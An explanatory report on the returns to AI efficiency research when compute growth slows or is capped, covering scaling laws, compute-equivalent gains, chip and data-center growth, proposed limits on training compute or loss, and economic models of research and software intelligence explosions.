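# Returns to efficiency research when compute growth slows or is restricted

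## The bitter lesson and how an efficiency gain is measured

Efficiency research in artificial intelligence looks for methods that reach a given level of performance with less computation. The methods can change a model's design, its training procedure or its training data. Alongside this research, developers have for more than a decade used several times more computation to train each generation of leading models than the one before. That growth could slow because governments restrict exports of advanced chips, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and some policy proposals would cap the size of training runs by agreement. A compute plateau is a period in which the computation available for training grows little or not at all.

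It is an open question whether efficiency research becomes more or less valuable when compute plateaus. Discussions of it usually start with *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and reward).

### Sutton's argument

Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. His argument has three premises. First, the cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Second, two general methods, search and learning, can use almost any amount of extra computation to improve performance. Third, knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at first but later stops helping and then limits progress, because it takes up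 research time and makes systems too complicated to benefit from more computation.

In each of his examples, methods built on human knowledge lost to methods that relied on search or statistics. Chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He chose these examples to make a point, and the essay doesn't count cases that went the other way.

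Sutton's argument assumes that computation keeps growing, and a compute plateau would remove that premise. He mentioned in passing that if the supply were constant, using human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". His other premises would still partly hold. Search and learning would still turn computation into performance, and if compute stopped growing at today's very high level, the methods that already work best at that scale would continue to do so. Hand-written rules may stop helping whether or not compute grows. The harm he attributed to built-in knowledge depends more on growth, since a method that cannot use extra computation loses little if none arrives.

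Efficiency research also differs from building human knowledge into a system. For example, a better rule for dividing a budget between model size and data contains nothing about chess or grammar. Sutton does not forbid such work. He wrote that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. The successful systems he cites also include a good deal of efficiency engineering. The chess program ran on special hardware, and the vision networks still use convolution, which saves many operations by applying one small filter across a whole image.

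Efficiency and scale do not compete as long as a new method's advantage survives as compute grows. A method that gets the same result from half the operations should then get a better result from all of them, and a developer with ten times the compute can copy it and benefit too. In that case, a plateau in compute does not change which methods are good. But some advantages disappear at scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites work in which filtering training data helped at small amounts of compute and stopped being worthwhile at large ones. Other methods can look useless in small trials and overtake the old method only above a certain level of training compute, called the crossover point. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of efficiency that accounts for scale.

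### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an estimate that is still in general use. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through a model with N parameters costs roughly 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice that. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

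C = 6ND

operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. It is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would score 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using it to compare developers and published the record of OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from those figures that the logarithm of perplexity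 fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Loss can fall because of a bigger compute budget or a better method, so a fall in loss alone does not show how much the method improved, which is what matters when compute plateaus.

Scaling laws are a first step towards measuring an efficiency gain. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as each of these grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. They also concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much data.

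At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that rule by training over 400 models. In one set of experiments they fixed a compute budget, spent it on models of many sizes, and plotted the final loss against size. Each budget produced a valley. The smallest models lacked capacity, and the largest used up the budget before they had processed enough text. As the budget rose, the bottom of the valley moved in such a way that model size and data grew in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times more compute. They fitted the results with

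L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the last is the extra loss from limited training data.

When C = 6ND is fixed, adding parameters (N) means training on fewer tokens (D). Loss is lowest when a small shift between the two no longer reduces it, which gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, the optimal D/N is (B/A)^(1/α) at any compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an exponent of about 0.35 in its derivation. With that exponent, B must be about 2.85 times A to give the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

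Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new split by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. The team acknowledged that two large runs are limited evidence for a law. Other groups have since replicated the finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although one of them found that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

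The source of the earlier error matters to anyone who judges methods by small experiments. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan rule and then investigated it in more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute, which started at 0.84 on one dataset. Counting the operations in the model's final layer, which make up a larger share of the total in small models, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase of training that took up most of a small model's run, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the remaining training settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, the Hoffmann value. The old rule, which influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, was therefore largely a product of settings that did not suit small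 models.

The corrected rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often depart from it on purpose, training a small model far past 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheap to run. The rule also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) limits that assumption to the compute-bound case and uses other formulas when data or model size is the constraint. The unit may also need revising, since the experiments in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) tie the best model size to bytes of text instead of tokens.

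### The compute-equivalent gain

Loss falls slowly as compute grows. If developers always split compute optimally between model size and training data, the Hoffmann formula implies that ten times more compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above E, and twice the compute removes about 10 percent. A raw difference in loss gives little sense of how large an improvement is, so researchers convert it into the amount of compute that would have produced the same reduction.

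Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert performance gains into equivalent training compute so that they can compare techniques as different as web browsing and step-by-step prompting. They measure the old and new methods' performance at the same training compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new one. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so if the old method needs five times the compute, the gain is 5. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, represents this as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against compute, and multiplies the gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute". Davidson and colleagues warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful as five times the training, because extra training tends to help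 on many tasks and a technique may help on only one.

A single figure also doesn't show whether an efficiency gain depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. An improvement is scale-independent if f(C) is constant, and scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C, usually by growing.

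The slopes of the two scaling laws determine how the gain changes with compute. Suppose the loss above E falls as C^−a under the old method and as C^−b under the new one. Then the gain f(C) is proportional to C^(1−a/b). If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant. If the new slope is steeper, the gain keeps growing with compute as long as both laws hold. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.067 for the LSTM, a type of network that was standard in language modelling before 2017, and 0.093 for the Transformer that replaced it. With those slopes, the gain nearly doubles for every tenfold rise in compute.

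The gain from moving from the Kaplan rule to the Hoffmann rule depends on scale in a less regular way. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Hoffmann formula was correct, split a compute budget C according to the Kaplan rule, and calculated the resulting loss. They then worked out how much compute the best split would need to reach that loss. The table compares the results from their formula with a hypothetical improvement with a constant gain of 2.

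| Compute used by the old method (FLOP) | Compute needed at a constant gain of 2 | Gain from Kaplan to Hoffmann split | Compute needed with Hoffmann split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 | 2.9 × 10²¹ |
| 10²³ | 5 × 10²² | 7.3 | 1.4 × 10²² |

At 10²⁰ FLOP the corrected rule gives a smaller gain than the constant improvement, and a small laboratory could reasonably ignore it. At 10²³ FLOP its gain is more than three times as large. These gains are calculated, and Gundlach and colleagues note that for many models outsiders do not know which rule the developer followed.

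A compute plateau affects the two improvements differently. If compute stopped at 10²², the constant gain would still be 2, and the gain from the better split would stay at 3.4 instead of growing. As budgets rose from 10²² to 10²³, the gain from the better split more than doubled without any further research, so measuring only the gap to the old method would have shown steady algorithmic progress. The choice of baseline can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same improved design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

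Three methods come up repeatedly in the evidence. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind most current language models. Its attention mechanism lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. Mixture of experts splits a model into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at a constant factor of 2, but Forethought thinks it probably grows with compute. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can look extremely efficient because the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

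### What the evidence has to settle

While compute budgets grow, waiting is a close substitute for an efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a twofold efficiency gain is equivalent to about six months of growth. If compute stops growing, waiting no longer helps, and a twofold efficiency gain may be the only improvement available that year.

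However, the supply of gains may also shrink. Scale-dependent improvements stop growing when compute does. Those with a crossover point above the plateau stay out of reach, and researchers may never notice them because the new method will lose in every trial they can run. The evidence therefore needs to cover both whether efficiency research still produces gains when compute stops growing and whether those gains are worth more than they were while it grew. A laboratory might find half as many improvements as before and still be right to spend more on looking for them.

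## How fast compute is growing and what could limit it

Compute is still growing by a factor of 2.5 to 5 a year, depending on whether one counts the AI chips sold, the largest data center or the largest training run.

### Chips, data centers and training runs

Chip sales are growing most slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, in a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. By January 2026, all the AI chips ever sold had the computing power of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute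 hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Compute would keep growing for some time even if chip sales stopped growing. After steady 2.5-fold annual growth, all the chips ever sold add up to about five quarters of current sales. If quarterly sales then stayed flat, the total stock would grow by about 80 percent in the first year and 45 percent in the second, ignoring chips that wear out.

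The largest single sites are growing faster than sales. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in September 2024 was Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and the largest in June 2025 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with the equivalent of 300,000. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months before then.

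The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fastest of all. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that it grows four- to fivefold a year. *AI 2040*, a policy plan that Forethought describes, assumes the largest runs now use 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training runs cannot outgrow the chip supply forever. If the compute used in the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's chips or its duration has to grow about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly tenfold in five years. The growth of training runs will therefore probably fall towards the growth of chip sales, even without new obstacles. At 2.5-fold growth, a twofold efficiency gain is equivalent to nine months of compute growth, compared with six months at 4.1-fold.

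### What could slow growth further

Electricity is one possible limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in July 2026 that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's usage. Even when power is short, compute can grow as new chips do more operations per watt. Shortages affect the largest sites first, which gives developers a reason to spread their chips over several places.

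AI chips need fast memory, which manufacturers stack beside the processor and connect to it in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging would limit the number of complete chips, however many processors factories can make. Methods that use less memory would then be worth more than methods that only reduce arithmetic.

Funding could also limit compute growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors, who can refuse.

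Even with enough money, large projects take longer than small ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each level of investment takes. A laboratory that spends under $30 million can rent chips almost at once, and one that spends up to $1 billion can buy them in about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a very large data center or a power plant takes two to three. A new cutting-edge chip factory costs about $300 billion and takes four to five years. A developer that waits for results before each increase in spending can therefore increase it less often as the projects grow. It can order early instead, but then it risks the money before it knows whether the last increase was worthwhile.

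### Five situations that reward different research

People use "slower compute growth" for situations that have little in common. The table separates five of them.

| Situation | What is scarce | Efficiency that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slows for every developer | Compute for training, experiments and running models | Any gain that works at the compute already available |
| One group faces restrictions and others do not | That group's compute compared with its rivals' | Copying published methods, distillation, and getting more out of weaker chips |
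| A rule caps training runs | Operations allowed in one run | More capability per counted operation |
| Data runs out while compute does not | Fresh text | More learning per token, even if it costs more compute |
| Compute is plentiful but scattered | Communication between sites | Training that exchanges updates rarely |

Compute growth may still be fast after it slows for everyone. At 2.5-fold a year, compute rises tenfold in two and a half years, so improvements that depend on scale keep getting better. Developers can also free compute for training by reducing the compute their finished models need to run.

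A restricted group can learn from the others by copying their methods and distilling their stronger models, which is impossible when every developer stops at the same level. But its own discoveries may not close the gap. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, which is subject to chip export controls. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a scale-independent improvement and American laboratories adopt it, the ratio is still nine to one. If the benefit of the improvement grows with compute, the American laboratories gain more from it. Parrack adds that extra compute also allows more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel.

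A cap on the compute used in each training run does not limit the total compute used for experiments. A developer could use its spare chips to run many trials at or below the cap, so this may be the situation where efficiency research yields the most relative to the resources it needs. The developer would also have a reason to shift work to activities the rule does not count, such as using one model to write training text for another or letting a finished model reason longer about each question.

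Saving compute helps little when data runs out. In the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a fixed supply of training tokens, D, fixes the term B/D^β. More compute then only allows a larger model, and the loss cannot fall below that term plus the unavoidable loss E. A method that uses ten times as many operations to learn more from each token may be worthwhile in this case, although a compute-limited laboratory would reject it.

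Scattering chips across distant sites wastes compute in a different way, because standard training exchanges updates between chips at every step and links between sites are much slower than links inside a building. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, a developer can accept a method that needs more arithmetic but less communication.

### Forecasts of progress under slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how slower compute growth would affect AI agents' time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is how long a person needs to do the software tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

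In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, with a factor A for the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E here means experiment compute, and λ and β are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β. As A rises, the same experiment compute gives a smaller percentage improvement. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, E has to grow too, and in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of E.

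In this model, slower compute growth therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the research that improves algorithms. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate and the time horizon follows a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Efficiency research cannot make up for the slowdown, because it also depends on compute.

The researchers tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95 percent after correcting for how well each model's compute was split between model size and training data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers did not consider the test decisive.

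The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as results from the largest models hint they might, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

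The result depends heavily on the assumption that only experiment compute limits research. That assumption rules out automated researchers rapidly improving AI software without more hardware. In another version of the model, the number of human researchers also matters, and halving compute growth cuts progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. This version uses the growth rate of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year, but automated researchers could multiply much faster. In this version, progress continues even if compute stops growing, as long as research labour keeps growing.

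Events since the forecast are hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. Cotra and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Worldwide chip sales, meanwhile, have grown at a roughly constant rate since 2024. The comparison is imperfect because one company's training runs can grow faster than total chip sales, and because loss and time horizon are different measures. Still, it suggests that research can speed up without hardware growth speeding up as much.

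### Caps on compute and caps on loss

Some proposals would slow growth on purpose. Forethought discusses *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the largest runs today. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today, so the paper also proposes restricting algorithmic research.

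Forethought thinks the threefold figure is too high for a world with a compute cap, because many past gains depended on growing compute. Using the work of Gundlach and colleagues, it compares efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025, which were an estimated 21,400-fold as compute actually rose but 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every seven, and the run at the cap would need about seven years to catch up. Even that rate may be too fast, since most of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer.

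*AI 2040* instead proposes that governments slow algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing more than fourfold a year, to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought doubts that this would work, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs get larger.

A third proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would limit the share of companies' compute that goes to capabilities research, with independent auditors verifying how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. The limit would directly restrict efficiency research, which needs compute for experiments.

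In November 2026 Pachocki proposed limiting loss instead of compute. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. A developer that doubles its efficiency can train a better model under a cap on compute, but under a cap on loss it reaches the same limit with half the compute, which saves money without improving prediction. A METR staff member, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), preferred perplexity to compute alone because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

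However, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that under a limit on loss, companies would keep finding better algorithms and leave them unused. Capabilities could jump if someone stole those algorithms or a company broke the agreement. They still think the limit would be better than none, and note that nearly every way to slow AI leaves something that could later speed it up again. Shifting compute away from research, for example, leaves chips that a company could shift back.

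Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea but saw three problems with using loss as the limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the training stage that follows pretraining. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scores 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3. The limit would therefore stop the weaker model first. Second, developers could raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

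The second problem is that, by the definition of loss, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing Z, even though it could still be extremely capable, as Larsen and colleagues point out. Even honest comparisons of loss can mislead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes their loss per token look lower than OpenAI's.

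*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) gives a rough estimate of how fast AI would progress under a limit on loss. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict capability scores from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52 percent as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies barred from better pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

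## What economic models say about research under fixed compute

Sutton's advice to back the methods that use more computation depends on how long a researcher has to wait for that computation. Suppose a laboratory trains its models with an amount of compute C₀ and has two ideas that it cannot combine. Idea A gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 at any scale. Idea B gives a gain of

0.5 × (C/C₀)^0.3

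so at the laboratory's present compute B is half as efficient as the existing method, and it improves as compute grows. B matches the existing method when (C/C₀)^0.3 reaches 2, which takes about 10 times more compute. It overtakes A at 3, which takes about 39 times more.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Years until B matches the existing method | Years until B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1.4 | 2.3 |
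| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 | 14 |
| None | Never | Never |

If compute grows fivefold a year, B becomes worthwhile within an ordinary research project, which is the situation Sutton had in mind. At 2.5-fold growth, the recent pace of chip sales, that takes four years. The wait also depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody knows precisely for a new idea. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.3, B would need 243 times more compute, or six years at 2.5-fold growth.

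If compute stops growing at 100 times C₀, B gives a gain of 2 and stays ahead of A. If it stops at 20 times C₀, B gives 1.2, and A remains the better choice. The level at which compute stops growing therefore matters as much as the fact that it stops. Two laboratories can also test the same two ideas carefully and reach opposite conclusions, both correct, if one has 50 times the compute of the other.

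### Researchers and experiment compute

Laboratories also have to find such ideas, which takes research labour and compute for experiments. The value of efficiency research on a plateau depends partly on how well more labour can make up for compute that has stopped growing. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is labour (human or automated), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output.

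At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, the formula becomes F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. Adding researchers while K stays fixed shrinks the L term towards zero, but the K term stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2, however many researchers are added.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
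| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling rises from 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 512 at 0.9. With an elasticity just below 1, fixed compute would therefore hardly constrain a lab for years, even though in theory it would eventually stop progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of the two, so it should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The elasticity is the size of that response. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

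The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute depends heavily on how compute is measured. Measuring it in operations gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour substitutes easily for compute. The other estimate was based on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training run, so compute was measured as research compute divided by training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because operations became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

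Both estimates have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later forecast by Whitfill and colleagues put training at a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. A wrong ratio doesn't distort the estimates if it stays constant, but both could be wrong if it drifted. The assumption is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version, because a constant ratio means a constant number of experiments, which is the input whose effect that version is supposed to measure. If the plain version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result, but it did. The plain version's elasticity also fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, with another way of calculating compute prices.

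The near-frontier version predicts little gain from adding researchers, but it does not predict that a plateau would slow research. The number of near-frontier experiments stays the same whether compute grows or plateaus, because research compute and training compute either rise together or both stay flat. A cap on the size of single training runs could increase that number. In the plain version, a plateau slows the growth of research input, but hiring or automation can compensate.

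Whitfill and colleagues take a middle position when they add staff to their forecast. They use an elasticity of 1 and give labour about two thirds of the weight, based on an estimate for OpenAI. With fixed compute, ten times as many researchers would then raise research input by a factor of 4.7.

### The returns to software research

Discoveries usually get harder as a field matures, so more research input does not translate directly into more efficiency. Economists summarise this with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If E is cumulative research effort and S is software efficiency, then S is proportional to E^r.

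On a compute plateau, steady efficiency progress requires a growing research workforce. If a laboratory has a fixed number of human researchers, its cumulative research effort E rises by the same amount every year. Each doubling of E then takes twice as long as the last, and efficiency gains slow down at any value of r. If staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, E doubles about every 18 months and efficiency doubles r times in that period.

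Automated researchers could supply one. Once AI systems can do all the research, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Effort then grows in proportion to S, so

dE/dt ∝ E^r

Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is above 1, growth accelerates without any new hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates the threshold with a toy example in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers now running need three months, so progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks, so progress speeds up. In a more general calculation, where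 the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last at r = 0.7, but efficiency still improves roughly 30-fold in the first year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected published estimates of r and added a new one.

| What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
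|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli's figure is a ratio of two growth rates. Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. The efficiency rate comes mainly from the fall in the compute that open models need to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after removing hardware improvements. The data are limited, and the plausible range for efficiency growth is about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

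In Tadepalli's model, research progress accelerates only if efficiency improves and AI automates more research tasks, both fast enough. Better efficiency alone gives a laboratory more AI labour for the tasks it has already automated, but the tasks humans still do then limit progress. Automating more tasks without better efficiency spreads the same compute over more work. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, a share Tadepalli does not regard as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them.

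When the stock of chips is fixed, the automated workforce can grow only if existing models need less compute to run, so each efficiency gain also speeds up later research. The crossover calculation leaves out this benefit. However, Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is well below 1, an r above 1 isn't enough to sustain accelerating progress.

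Another problem is that r describes research effort, and nobody has a good measure of how much effort a more capable AI system adds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this the hardest link in the loop to measure and suggests an indirect method. If AI labour depends on the number of AI researchers times capability raised to a power γ (a different γ from the weight in the formula above), then a 1 percent rise in capability adds γ × S_K percent to research effort, where S_K is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For example, with γ = 2 and S_K = 0.1, a 10 percent rise in capability would add only about 2 percent to effort.

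Recent evidence suggests this link has strengthened. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI assistance. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, took this as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that the loop would accelerate with compute held fixed (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

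### Gains that grow with compute and their effect on r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, using data from years when compute was growing. If some of the measured efficiency growth came from running old ideas at larger scale, the numerator is too large for a world with fixed compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with numbers he says he made up. In his example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain in small training runs and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory discovers it while its runs are small, then scales up a thousandfold. An analyst who compares the start and the end credits research with a fourfold gain, but if compute had stayed fixed at the smaller scale, the discovery would have given only a 1.1-fold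 gain.

He accepts the objection but thinks the bias is small, because he guesses that companies compare each new model with the one just before it. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the successor, so the company records a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model using the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

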